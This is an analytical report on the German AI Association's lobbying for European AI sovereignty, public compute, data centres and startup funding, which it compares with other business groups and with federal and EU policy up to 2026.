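# The KI Bundesverband's advocacy for European AI sovereignty, compute and startup funding

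## Who is the KI Bundesverband, and what does it mean by AI sovereignty?

The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) is a Berlin-based trade association of AI companies in Germany. Its full name is Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V. It lobbies the federal government, the German parliament (the Bundestag) and the EU institutions on behalf of firms that build AI, many of them startups. It mainly argues that Germany and Europe rely too heavily on American and Chinese AI companies, and that the state should respond by providing computing power, capital, public contracts and easier access to data.

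The goal is usually called digital sovereignty, meaning the ability of a state, its firms and its citizens to develop, choose and control the digital technology they rely on. People who use the term disagree about how much of that technology must be produced domestically, and much of the dispute over the association's programme comes from this disagreement.

### Leadership and members

AI entrepreneurs founded the KI Bundesverband in March 2018. By late June it had more than 50 member firms, according to its position paper *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), which over 40 members wrote without pay. Fabian Beringer, Jörg Bienert and Rasmus Rothe formed the first board. Bienert, who had sold his data company ParStream to the American network firm Cisco in 2015, later chaired the association for years.

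In November 2025 the members elected Rothe as chair for a term ending in 2028 (KI Bundesverband, 2025). Bienert moved into the management. Rise of AI's *Jörg Bienert*, a speaker profile from a Berlin AI conference, lists him as co-managing director of the association, head of LEAM GmbH (the company that grew out of the association's initiative for large European AI models) and leader of Soofi. Soofi is a project to build a European foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that many applications can build on.

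Rothe co-founded Merantix, a venture studio where teams build AI startups. The other board members are Andreas Blattmann of the model developer Black Forest Labs; Robert Kilian of the legal AI company Noxtua; Annika von Mutius of the recruitment startup Empion; and Philipp Müller of Signatrix, which sells image-recognition software to retailers. Only Blattmann comes from a company known chiefly for its foundation models. The others work at or near the application side of the industry, where companies often benefit from using the best available model, whoever made it.

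At the same meeting, the association opened membership to established companies with their own AI teams. To qualify, a company needs an AI department with at least ten full-time employees. The KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026) lists the first 15 to join, including the engine maker Deutz, the retailer Tchibo and the IT firms Cancom and Atruvia. Rothe presents the change as a bridge between AI developers and German industry. It may also make the association's position on sovereignty harder to maintain, since a company that mainly buys AI has less reason than a seller to care where the supplier is based.

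In that June 2026 announcement, the association said it had more than 650 member companies. The Bundestag's lobby register, in which interest groups disclose their money, staff, aims and submissions, listed 635 members on 31 May 2026, of which 569 were organisations and 66 were individuals (Lobbyregister, *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V*, 2026). The small difference in total membership could be due to new members joining in June. The difference in the number of companies is larger because the association seems to have counted individuals as companies.

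The association belongs to the European AI Forum, a Brussels federation of national AI associations, for its work at the EU level. It has also announced a partnership with the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, a group that promotes high-risk research. The KI Bundesverband's *German AI Association and Joint European Disruptive Initiative partner* presents this partnership too as serving European digital sovereignty.

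### Who pays for it

Judging by its entry in the register, the association is a small lobby. In 2025 it spent between 70,001 and 80,000 euros on lobbying (the register uses ranges) and had the equivalent of one full-time employee working on it. Membership fees, its only listed main source of income, brought in 180,001 to 190,000 euros, or less than 300 euros per member. It reported no donations and no public grant above 10,000 euros.

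Far more money flows through a subsidiary, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz (AKI), a non-profit company that the association wholly owns. AKI's formal purpose is to promote research, but it also lobbies for the association, which paid it nothing for this in 2025. AKI reports another 70,001 to 80,000 euros of lobbying expenditure and another full-time post in its own entry, the Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2026). If the two entries don't overlap, lobbying expenditure totals about 140,000 to 160,000 euros and there are two full-time posts, twice what the association's entry alone shows.

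AKI names public grants as its first source of income. The six it lists for 2025 add up to between 1.60 and 1.66 million euros:

- The largest, just under a million euros, came from a federal programme for coal regions and went to AI Village, an innovation campus.
- Just under 200,000 euros from the federal economics ministry supported a digital centre for smaller companies in Franconia.
- The European Commission paid for three projects, one of which consists of events and a study on a European ecosystem for large language models. Together they brought in 350,000 to 380,000 euros.
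- The economics ministry gave 70,001 to 80,000 euros for Soofi, where AKI leads the consortium and handles project management and communications.

The other disclosed sums are much smaller. Die KI Stiftung Heilbronn, a foundation, donated 180,001 to 190,000 euros, and 19 member organisations paid 150,001 to 160,000 euros in fees. Public money therefore makes up more than four fifths of AKI's combined grants, donations and fees, a total that excludes its commercial income. The grants pay for named projects, and none of them is for lobbying. But the association, which asks the state to fund European AI, owns a company that relies mainly on state funding, partly for European AI projects. This seems relevant when reading the association's proposals.

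The disclosures only partly show whether American technology companies help fund the association. Lobby groups must name anyone whose fees exceed both 10,000 euros and a tenth of the total. AKI names the retail group's subsidiary REWE Digital, the logistics company Kühne & Nagel and the farm machinery maker Claas, while the association names nobody. The KI Bundesverband separately offers partnerships to established companies for 5,000 to 20,000 euros a year, with the top rate for those with more than a billion euros in turnover. A hyperscaler (a very large cloud provider, usually American, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) would owe 20,000 euros, which is over a tenth of either organisation's fees. None is named, so if partnership payments count as fees and the price list applied in 2025, no hyperscaler paid the full rate that year. This inference doesn't cover event sponsorship or commercial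 income. American firms could also be among the ordinary members, since the register gives only their number.

### Three arguments under one word

The association lists digital sovereignty as a goal in its standard description of itself but doesn't define it, so readers have to infer the meaning from its arguments. Its members want AI to serve European and democratic values, and they want Europe to become sovereign, which they say requires Germany and the EU to become attractive places for entrepreneurs.

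The oldest of these is about industrial value. In 2018 the association complained that German industry overlooked the country's own AI engineering firms and often turned to large foreign companies. Rothe went further on his election, saying that the link between German industry and German AI companies will decide whether Europe can secure value creation of its own and produce global champions. The reasoning is roughly that AI is becoming an input to most products and services, and the supplier of a scarce input takes a share of the profit. If the suppliers are all abroad, the profit and the know-how collect there too. This argument is plausible, and it is also the one that best fits the members' commercial interest. It justifies support for domestic firms on the same grounds as any industrial policy, but it doesn't show that Germany has lost control over anything.

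Another argument for sovereignty concerns control and values. In September 2021 Tina Klüwer, then on the association's board, joined ten other experts on the research ministry's new council for technological sovereignty. In a statement from the KI Bundesverband (2021), Klüwer argued that Europeans must shape key technologies at home and according to European values to preserve digital self-determination. The link between location and values is weak, because EU law binds both German companies and American companies that sell in Germany. Home production therefore adds something mainly where enforcement fails or where a foreign government can reach the data. The association also wants data-protection law adapted to AI so that the law doesn't slow down startups, which complicates the appeal to European values because many Europeans would count strict data protection among them.

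The third argument, about access to models that matter for security, is the most recent and probably the strongest. On 7 May 2026 the association sent a letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (Rothe, Abbou and colleagues, 2026), to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and nine federal ministries. The letter starts from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced AI. The test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the letter, Europe still has no access to such models, so it lacks a reliable picture of what they can do and is unprepared for their use by states or criminals.

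Rothe and colleagues ask for four things:

- German and European AI systems for detecting, analysing and repelling AI-driven cyberattacks, because dependence on other countries for security-critical models is "strategically unacceptable".
- A place for AI models, both as a target and as a tool of attack, in the national cybersecurity strategy, in the federal security office's baseline protection rules and in the work of the EU's cybersecurity agency.
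- A national task force from business, research and the security authorities, with a clear mandate and a tight schedule, to study advanced models and develop defences.
- National research funding for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

The association filed this letter in the lobby register under a broader demand, a national AI safety institute for Germany, but the letter never mentions such an institute. This is a little odd, because the British test is a better argument for an institute than for most of what the association does request in the letter. Britain has no equivalent of Mythos either. Its government learned what the model could do because it had a body with the staff and access to test it. If the problem is ignorance, a German institute and an agreement with the developers would largely solve it, at a small fraction of the cost of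 competing models. The case for European models also depends on the premise that a foreign company or its government might refuse or withdraw access when it matters. The association clearly believes this, and its complaint about Mythos is an example of Europe not getting access, but it doesn't argue the point in the letter or estimate what a European equivalent would cost or how long it would take. The register publishes what interest groups send to the government but not the government's replies.

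### Which dependence the demands address

A country can depend on others for its chips and still control its data, or train its own models on rented foreign machines. The table therefore separates the layers of sovereignty and compares each with the 15 demands in the association's register entry of June 2026. Compute means the processing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

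| Layer | Form of dependence | What the association asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchase of AI processors from foreign makers such as Nvidia | Nothing specific |
| Cloud and data centres | Compute rented from hyperscalers | Company access to public machines now largely reserved for research; more public and private data centres; faster permits and suitable energy supply |
| Models | Use of foundation models from abroad | Domestic models in the Deutschland-Stack, the government's planned technology platform for public administration; European systems for cyber defence |
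| Data | Foreign control of data, or too little data for domestic developers | Data-protection law adapted to AI; linked public registers |
| Applications | Purchase of finished AI products from abroad | Subsidies for established firms that try out AI; public contracts for German AI companies |

The association mentions sovereignty or dependence in describing only five of its 15 demands: those on infrastructure, access to public compute, procurement, the Deutschland-Stack and the safety institute. It justifies the others, which cover matters such as startup finance, paperwork and company law, on grounds of competitiveness. In the data layer, too, the aim is mostly to give domestic developers more data to work with, and to a lesser extent to keep data out of foreign hands.

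The empty row for chips matters because every new German data centre needs processors. On 19 October 2026 the federal government announced a cooperation with Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring more of its chips to Germany. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, judged such a deal sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. The same is true of the association's infrastructure programme. Domestic data centres reduce one kind of exposure, since a foreign provider can switch off a rented service, while chips that a German operator owns keep running if relations worsen. But the next generation of chips would still have to come from the same supplier.

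### The case for openness

Other business groups accept the goal of digital sovereignty but reject the idea that it depends on where a supplier comes from. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large international software companies, notes in a position paper that the term has no agreed definition and compares five from German and EU bodies. None of these definitions requires full self-sufficiency. The federal security office explicitly rules it out and recommends building up European technology while using foreign products safely. The digital industry association Bitkom stresses the freedom to change suppliers. ZenDiS, the federal centre for digital sovereignty in public administration, goes furthest, wanting the state to be free of uncontrollable dependence on single suppliers or third countries. The KI Bundesverband's demand for less reliance on non-European suppliers is closest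 to ZenDiS's position.

AmCham Germany's *Digitale Souveränität durch Offenheit* (2026) makes the fullest argument on the other side. AmCham, the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany, defines sovereignty as a practical ability to act, which depends on being able to choose and switch suppliers. It argues that if the state shuts out global suppliers, competition weakens, costs rise, and German exporters face standards that nobody else uses. It also cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for the estimate that 75 percent of AI's potential value lies in applications. AmCham concludes that Europe gains most by building on the world's best models, and that public buyers should judge suppliers on security features and contract terms, never on origin. Staff of Salesforce and Cisco chair the committee behind the paper, so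 the committee has as direct a stake in the question as the KI Bundesverband's members do.

The KI Bundesverband and AmCham are closer in their positions than their slogans suggest. Both want open standards, and nothing in the association's register entry would stop a German company from buying an American model. AmCham's most alarming estimate, a loss of two thirds of the potential economic gains, is for a scenario of restricted access to global AI, which the association doesn't request. They mainly disagree about procurement, where the association wants new legal grounds for awarding public contracts specifically to German AI companies and AmCham opposes any such preference.

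The strength of the openness argument seems to depend on the layer. Cloud services and applications have many suppliers, and a customer with portable data and a second provider can leave. The Business Software Alliance adds that contracts bind cloud providers, that their European data centres belong to subsidiaries under European law, and that European suppliers can also go bankrupt or be hacked. These are reasonable points about ordinary commercial risk, but they are less reassuring if a government orders a company to stop, since a contract offers little protection against that. They also don't address the Mythos case, where freedom to switch is of little use because only one company has the model and it isn't for sale. AmCham Germany itself counts access to first-rate products among the preconditions of sovereignty, and the complaint in the May letter is that Europe had no such access.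 The openness camp can fairly reply that the association has yet to show that Europe could build an equivalent, and that its own members, most of whom don't train frontier models, would bear the expense if the attempt failed.

In *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), published by the digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain respond to Chancellor Friedrich Merz's speech at the government's digital summit. They argue that federal digital policy is mostly industrial policy and that dependence on the big American companies keeps growing. Merz wants Germany to work on its own models and use foreign ones until its own are ready. Ehbauer and Kolain reply that governments have followed this double strategy for decades and the dependence has deepened. They also note that critical voices from civil society were barely present at the summit.

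The critics are targeting the government, and the association would largely agree with their diagnosis. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that industrial policy has been too timid. The record of growing dependence can't settle which of them is right, because it is consistent with both a weak policy and a misdirected one. The criticism is stronger against the association's argument from values. If sovereignty includes citizens' control over technology, a programme for it should contain something that increases this control. The closest of the association's 15 demands is a plan to link public registers, so that people no longer have to give the authorities the same information twice.

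## What has it asked of Germany's national AI strategy?

The federal government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018 and planned to spend three billion euros on it by 2025. The research, economics and labour ministries ran it jointly. They promised more research, including at least 100 new professorships, and help for smaller companies that wanted to use AI. In 2020 the government raised the sum to five billion euros through its pandemic stimulus package and announced extra supercomputers and AI clusters of international standing.

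Much of the five billion euros stayed unspent. The KI Bundesverband (2023) put spending up to May 2023 at only 1.28 billion. Bitkom's *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* cites a 2024 OECD report for an estimated total of 3.5 billion by the end of 2025. Annual spending would have had to roughly triple after May 2023 for both figures to be right, so they may count different things, such as money paid out and money committed.

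A larger AI budget won't help much if the government can't spend the one it has. The association seems to mostly agree, since it has complained at least as much about how ministries divide and manage the money as about the total.

### The joint digital budget and the action plan

The Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats, who governed from late 2021, had agreed on a joint digital budget in their coalition agreement, but they postponed it when they settled the 2023 federal budget in November 2022. The KI Bundesverband (2022) called the postponement "fatal" for Germany as a technology location, although it welcomed higher spending on AI and data infrastructure. It wanted the joint budget to pay for flagship projects, which are large, internationally visible and attract companies and researchers. In the same statement, it called investment in its AI voucher, a subsidy for established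 firms that try out AI, essential. Funding vouchers is nearly the opposite of funding flagship projects, because it spreads small sums over many companies.

By August 2023 the government still hadn't delivered the joint budget. The association considered its introduction "more than doubtful" and complained that the draft 2024 budget cut AI spending across the ministries.

The association made that complaint in response to the research ministry's new AI action plan, which it otherwise liked. It wrote that Germany had enough good strategy papers and too little implementation. Its main demand was that the ministries pool their money for critical problems, above all the shortage of compute, instead of each spreading it over many small measures. Germans call such spreading the watering-can principle, and the association has used the phrase ever since. The ministries apparently didn't pool their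 money, because in 2025 Bitkom still described separate units running the programmes for data, compute, research and skills, with some measures duplicating or contradicting each other.

The association is probably right that a few large projects are better for compute. Bitkom blames fragmented funding for Germany's many medium-sized data centres, which are a poor substitute for a few powerful ones when a company wants to train a large model. The case for large projects is weaker when the goal is to get ordinary companies to use AI. Bitkom cites KI4KMU, a programme that helps smaller firms pay for AI projects with universities and startups, where applications exceeded the budget six to eight times over. This demand suggests that small grants can reach firms that a flagship project wouldn't, although it doesn't prove that the grants work, and Bitkom itself calls the evidence anecdotal. A large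 project also risks more money on one technology and one set of managers.

### From the coalition's collapse to a new government

After the governing coalition broke up in November 2024, the KI Bundesverband (2024) called for new elections and asked the government and opposition to keep passing urgent laws until then. It also wanted clarity about the budget and more support for key technologies. The government had lost its majority and could promise little. A table of digital projects in the Lobbyregister lists three reforms that failed because the coalition collapsed: a second law to improve companies' access to capital, changes to private pensions, and a reform of public procurement.

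The association then wrote its most comprehensive paper of the period. The KI Bundesverband's *Stärkung des KI-Standorts Deutschland* (2024), number SG2412200031 in the lobby register, has 14 pages and six aims:

- coordination and centralisation of AI and digital policy
- powerful infrastructure
- more use of AI in established companies
- pragmatic implementation of AI regulation
- a stronger role for the state as a driver of innovation
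- attractive conditions for finance and investment

The association sent the paper to the Chancellery and the ministries for economic affairs, health, and digital affairs and transport on 17 December 2024, and to members of the Bundestag two days later. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had lost a confidence vote on 16 December, so the recipients in government could no longer do much with it. The parties preparing for the February election were probably more useful readers. The association didn't list the research ministry as a recipient, although it shared responsibility for the AI strategy and had written the action plan.

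The register also contains the Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz's *Stärkung des KI-Standorts Deutschland* (2024), with the same description, length, recipients and dates. Since the academy lobbies for the association, this is almost certainly one submission listed twice.

After the election the association worked with eco, the internet industry's trade association. In their paper *Ein KI-Ökosystem für Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, Jörg Bienert, Andreas Weiss of eco and three co-authors asked for a nationwide AI strategy that companies could rely on for five years. They also proposed a Center for Sovereign AI (CESAI) in the Rhineland coal region to steer the development of open-source models and coordinate AI activities across Germany. The centre would be part of LEAM, the association's initiative for large European AI models. They wanted 150 million euros over four years for LEAM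 as a whole, with 90 percent from public funds for the region's economic transition, but were open to other sums and sources.

The central coordinator would belong to the association's own initiative, whose company Bienert heads. The paper also lists AI Village, the campus for which the association's subsidiary received its largest federal grant, among the institutions that qualify the region for the job. People who know the industry have an advantage as coordinators. But a centre that emerged from a lobby group's project would have an interest in which other projects receive support, and the paper doesn't explain who would supervise it.

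The KI Bundesverband's joint paper with eco also complicates its demand for flagships. In the press release *Veröffentlichung eines gemeinsamen Strategiepapiers mit dem eco* (2025), managing director Daniel Abbou repeated the association's objection to "watering can" funding, which spreads money thinly across many recipients. The joint paper, however, asks the state to support many small, excellent groups that build specialised models on top of a few base models. These positions are compatible if the state concentrates money on expensive, shared resources such as compute and base models, and spreads it more widely elsewhere. This is probably the best version of the association's position, and it is more sensible than the watering can slogan.

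Abbou asked for a "significant part" of the infrastructure programmes proposed by the conservative CDU/CSU and the SPD to be spent on digital and AI infrastructure. The association named no figure, so it is hard to judge whether any later budget meets the demand. Bitkom asked for at least ten billion euros over five years from the special fund for infrastructure.

The CDU/CSU and the SPD presented their coalition agreement on 9 April 2025. The KI Bundesverband (2025) welcomed its plans for AI infrastructure, its promise to make the state an anchor customer (a large, reliable early buyer) of the digital economy, and the first federal digital ministry. It said the ministry's success would depend on how the government set it up. Abbou said that the association would judge the government by its promises and that action had to follow quickly.

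In March, the association demanded, among other things, a dedicated AI strategy in the coalition agreement, and neither Abbou nor Bienert said that they had got it. Six weeks later, Bitkom's *Wie Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot werden kann* (2025) announced ten recommendations to the new government. The first was to continue the national AI strategy and fund it better, so the agreement apparently hadn't settled the matter.

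Between 2022 and 2025 the association's preference for coordination and flagships barely changed, but its reasons did. In 2022 it mostly cited the economic crisis. In November 2024 it cited geopolitical uncertainty and the previous day's American election result. By June 2026 it was citing AI-driven cyberattacks to justify a new institution, in *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). The association may have kept the same demand because it is a good idea, but companies that stand to benefit from it would also be likely to keep making it as the justifications changed.

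### The High-Tech Agenda

The new government's main programme for key technologies is the High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted on 30 July 2025, according to *Stellungnahme zu den Technologie Roadmaps der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland* (2026) by ZVEI, the electrical and digital industry association. The government followed it with roadmaps for the individual technologies, and eco (2025) welcomed the fact that AI came first among them. A questionnaire from the ErUM-Data-Hub, which supports data-heavy physics research, quotes the main AI target, which is for Germany to generate ten percent of its economic output with AI by 2030.

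The target at least gives AI policy a numerical goal, which Bitkom had said the old strategy lacked, but it will be hard to check. If a carmaker uses AI to inspect its paintwork, the government could count the whole car as AI-based output, only the inspection, or neither.

The association registered its project on the agenda on 30 June 2025, a month before the cabinet's decision. The KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung einer deutschen High-Tech-Agenda* (2025) supports a plan that the association says was already in the coalition agreement. It asks the federal government and the states for a coordinated strategy on technologies such as AI, with investment in research infrastructure and more incentives to turn research into companies. The association attached no paper to the entry. The coalition partners had agreed on the agenda in April, so the entry can't have put it on the government's list. The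 association may still have influenced the details in meetings, which would leave little trace in the register.

The government's priorities now fit the KI Bundesverband's wishes fairly well, but coordination still looks weak. The research ministry leads the High-Tech Agenda, so the new digital ministry hasn't brought AI policy into a single ministry. In July 2025 Bitkom (2025) asked for a coherent and transparent structure for the agenda, with digital tools to monitor progress. A year later, in *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, Lenhard, Detzer and other Green members of the Bundestag (2026) still listed coordination across ministries among the conditions that would decide whether the agenda works. Bitkom (2026) wrote that scaling up industrial AI was a problem of implementation and that Germany already knew what to do. The KI Bundesverband had said much the same about the national strategy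 in 2023.

Federal money for the AI strategy may also matter less than it did. In a preface to the final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, economics minister Katherina Reiche put investment in large German data-centre projects at around 12 billion euros in 2025. That is more than twice what the government had planned for the whole AI strategy up to 2025. But she also wrote that Germany had to catch up immediately on cloud services and high-performance computing.

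### Other groups with the same demands

The digital ministry and the focus on infrastructure are hard to credit to the association alone, because other groups asked for the same things, some of them earlier. In June 2024, six months before the association filed a paper with an almost identical title, the Wirtschaftsforum der SPD, a business forum close to the party, registered *Stärkung des KI-Standortes Deutschland* (2024), which called for better conditions for founders, finance and top-level research. In November 2024, Bitkom's *Re-Start Deutschland!* (2024) set out demands for the coming election. *Empfehlungen für die neue Bundesregierung*, by the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business council close to that party, called for targeted investment in digital infrastructure for AI. The parties that formed the government in 2025 therefore heard similar requests from organisations much closer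 to them.

| Demand | KI Bundesverband | Other associations | Federal policy since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordination | Centralised AI and digital policy; later CESAI as a national coordinator | Bitkom: a digital ministry and a national board for AI infrastructure | A digital ministry, with the High-Tech Agenda at the research ministry |
| Concentrated funding | A joint digital budget and flagship projects | Bitkom: merged programmes and a few powerful data centres | Plans for a German AI Gigafactory, a very large data centre with EU co-financing |
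| Long-term direction | A strategy that holds for five years | Bitkom: measurable targets | Ten percent of economic output from AI by 2030 |
| Money for infrastructure | A "significant part" of the infrastructure programmes | Bitkom: ten billion euros for AI over five years; Wirtschaftsrat der CDU: targeted investment | A commitment to strengthen AI infrastructure |

When several groups want the same policy, its adoption doesn't show which of them influenced the government. They may have had an effect together that none would have had alone, or the government may have reached the same view without them. A policy that closely followed a demand only the association made would be better evidence. CESAI is the most distinctive of the association's proposals for the national strategy, but neither Bienert nor Abbou mentioned it when they praised the coalition agreement a month later.

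The association has one documented mention in parliament, in an opposition motion of 2 July 2026. In it, Lenhard and colleagues from the Greens ask the government to list Germany's digital dependencies, especially those of public bodies and critical infrastructure, and to reduce the critical ones on a binding timetable. They name the association as a supporter of this approach to AI, citing a report by the broadcaster ZDF. The Greens had already asked for such a list in November 2025, so they were using the association to support their existing demand.

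The motion also contains better evidence for the association's worries about access than its own May letter on cybersecurity did. According to Lenhard and colleagues, the American government placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls in June 2026, and foreign users lost access.

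## What computing power and data does it want, and what has been provided?

Five years before those export controls, the association proposed that Europe train its own large AI models. It launched LEAM in 2021 in response to GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI had released the previous summer. In the KI Bundesverband's *Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf* (2021), LEAM's supporters complained that Germany lacked skilled staff, good data and, above all, compute. Their central demand was an energy-efficient computing facility for researchers, industry and startups to share.

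### LEAM and its data centre

In a concept paper of June 2022, the initiative asked for a high-performance data centre used only for AI, which would cost around 300 million euros, plus 20 million a year to run. The economics ministry then commissioned a feasibility study from the association, which published it the following January as *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023). The estimated cost was now about 380 million euros for construction and operation, according to eco's *Feasibility Study Determines Prerequisites for AI Applications Such as Chatbots in Germany* (2023). That equals the earlier estimate plus four years of running costs, so the plan may not have become more expensive.

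The planned centre would have a team of specialists to run hardware designed for large models, develop the models further and make them available to others. The team would also collect and clean training data, and write software that helps companies adapt a model to their own purposes. The study compared public, private and mixed financing, and eco describes a combination of public and private money.

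Bienert, then the association's president, argued in the foreword that Europe was about to repeat its experience with Google. Europeans had tried and failed to build a rival search engine, and Bienert asked whether they could still use the internet sensibly if Elon Musk bought Google's parent company. The example illustrates lock-in well, but it is also a warning about LEAM, which is likewise an attempt to build a European alternative.

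The survey evidence is weaker than it looks. eco reports that 71 percent of German AI companies focused on large language models, but this includes companies that use the models without developing them and so don't need a training centre. It also reports that more than 80 percent of the experts surveyed recommended building an AI ecosystem with base models that reflect European values. Interest in a model doesn't establish willingness to pay for the machines that train it.

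Several of the study's eight partners stood to benefit from the project. One was the AI consultancy Alexander Thamm, where Bienert was a partner. Another was Merantix Momentum, part of the group Rothe co-founded. Both companies sell AI services, which free German base models could make cheaper to build. Two research institutes that develop language models also took part. Their involvement doesn't discredit the estimate, because most people who know how to build such a centre work at places like these, but the ministry had asked the project's own initiator to judge its feasibility.

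In March 2023 the German government (Bundesregierung) answered questions about LEAM from the right-wing opposition party AfD. In its answer, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag paper 20/6231), the government rejected the association's view that a lack of compute acutely threatened digital sovereignty, but agreed that suppliers from outside Europe dominated the market for foundation models. It called the 300 million euros plausible but promised no money, because it was still reviewing the options, including using existing data centres. It also pointed to four AI service centres that offer compute and advice to universities and companies. The research ministry was giving them 55 million euros until 2025, about a seventh of what LEAM would have cost.

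The LEAM centre was apparently never built. In August 2023 Bienert was still warning in a KI Bundesverband statement that money for supercomputing had to arrive soon and in sufficient amounts. By March 2025 the association and eco had scaled LEAM down to a project mainly for models and coordination. A year later the government, citing research from 2025, wrote that Germany had no large commercial data centre used only for AI.

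A LEAM centre could probably have trained useful models for German companies, but it would have needed far more money to keep up with the largest developers for long. The European Commission now expects a single AI Gigafactory to cost at least four to five billion euros, more than ten times LEAM's budget.

### Soofi

The Soofi project continues LEAM's other aim, a European open model. AKI's federal grant for the project covers only AKI's own work in the consortium, so it is not a measure of the model's total cost.

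More public money could come through a planned "important project of common European interest" on AI, a type of joint industrial project that the EU lets member states subsidise. The government wants to use it to support a large shared AI model, among other things. The association and eco had named the same programme as a source of funding for the last stage of their LEAM plan.

### Research supercomputers

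The quickest way to give companies more compute is to let them use existing machines. The association wants companies to get this access through simple digital procedures, according to its Lobbyregister entry. AKI registered the same demand in June 2026, in the Lobbyregister's *Erleichterung des Zugangs zu öffentlich geförderter KI-Infrastruktur für KI-Unternehmen* (2026).

A simpler application form would help if paperwork is the main obstacle. But the association said, when arguing for LEAM, that Germany's supercomputers were often fully booked for long periods. If that is still true, a simpler form would only let companies join the queue sooner, and to give them more computing time the state would have to take it from researchers or buy more machines. Small allocations could still be worthwhile, because most of the association's members probably need to adapt existing models, which takes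 much less compute than training new ones.

The government has chosen to buy more computers, at least for researchers. Its national data centre strategy, the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, March 2026), includes plans to expand the university computing network for AI-based research and strengthen JAIF and HammerHAI, two EU-backed AI Factories in Germany that research and industry can build on. None of the measures it lists would open research supercomputers to companies in general.

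### Private data centres

For private data centres, the association wants faster permits, suitable energy infrastructure, workable regulation and tax incentives. It gives no figures in the register, such as a target electricity price or a maximum waiting time for a permit. The government's strategy covers all four subjects:

| Request | What the government plans | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Energy infrastructure | More freedom for grid operators to reserve capacity for data centres; model contracts for connections with limited power | Proposals to follow; the law has allowed flexible contracts since 2025 |
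| Faster permits | A review of procedures with operators; a concept for preferred sites | Early work, and states and municipalities handle most permits |
| Workable regulation | More practical rules on energy efficiency and waste heat | A bill planned for 2026 |
| Tax incentives | Write-offs of up to 30 percent for movable assets; lower corporate tax from 2028 | Already decided, but for all companies |

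The government also wants to compensate data centres for part of the carbon costs in their electricity price, but it needs the Commission's approval. Any measure that requires extra federal spending depends on future budgets. The association has largely got its subjects onto the government's agenda, but the government has so far only committed to examining or proposing many of the measures.

Grid connections may matter more than anything else in the table, because a tax break does little for a data centre that can't get electricity. Developers of battery storage have asked the transmission grid operators for connections totalling hundreds of gigawatts, while all German data centres together have about 3 gigawatts of IT capacity. Many of the battery projects may never get built, but they compete with data centres for grid connections.

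The German government aims to double data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030 and to at least quadruple capacity for AI. The AI target is less ambitious than it sounds, because the research institute Borderstep already expected capacity for AI and high-performance computing to roughly quadruple, from just under 500 megawatts in 2025 to about 2 gigawatts in 2030. The consultancy Deloitte expects demand of 4.8 gigawatts by 2030, but its 2025 figure is also much higher, at 1.6 gigawatts, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly. The government acknowledges that future demand for AI compute is unclear.

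### The letter on AI Gigafactories

The association's most specific demands on sovereignty concern the EU's AI Gigafactories, which EuroHPC will select. On 2 March 2026 its Brussels federation, the European AI Forum, sent a letter to EuroHPC's governing board and the Commission on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies. The page footers of the letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), name the KI Bundesverband and AKI, so they probably drafted it.

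The forum first asks EuroHPC to check whether non-European hyperscalers in a consortium would create structural dependencies, and to exclude any consortium that they dominate or control. EU law already allows such exclusions where foreign participation would harm the Union's strategic interests or security, but the forum wants the check to be mandatory. The request is fairly moderate, since a hyperscaler could still join as a minority partner.

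Its second demand is that European startups, smaller companies and research institutions get priority in using the machines. Users from outside the EU would need prior approval from EuroHPC, which would grant it only if their access served European strategic interests.

The EU did nearly the opposite on this point. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a digital-policy think tank, the tender published in July allows hyperscalers to act as anchor customers, especially in the first phase. The services they run at a site may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. Bidders that depend on a few large customers need only present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting a broader range of European customers.

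The EU's reason seems to be that a Gigafactory needs enough customers to repay billions in private investment, and European demand may be too small at first. Hyperscalers can sign large, long contracts, which is why operators of ordinary European data centres often lease new space to them. The forum is right that this could strengthen the companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. But if EuroHPC turned them away, someone else would have to pay for the empty capacity, and the forum doesn't explain who. Open Future raises the more basic question of whether European AI will need computing facilities of this kind and size.

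The other two demands are about national budgets. The forum wanted member states to be able to pay in stages, for example as construction progresses, because many had already adopted their 2026 budgets. The tender delays payment further, as public authorities commit in advance to buying computing time but pay for it only once the machines run. This is easier for finance ministries, but it leaves the consortium to raise the money for construction.

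Some states also wanted to use money from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. They had to sign contracts by June 2026 and pay out the money by August, and the forum asked the Commission to relax these deadlines or interpret them flexibly. The tender opened on 30 July, after the deadline for signing contracts, so without such a change the states probably couldn't use the recovery money.

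### Where the selection stands

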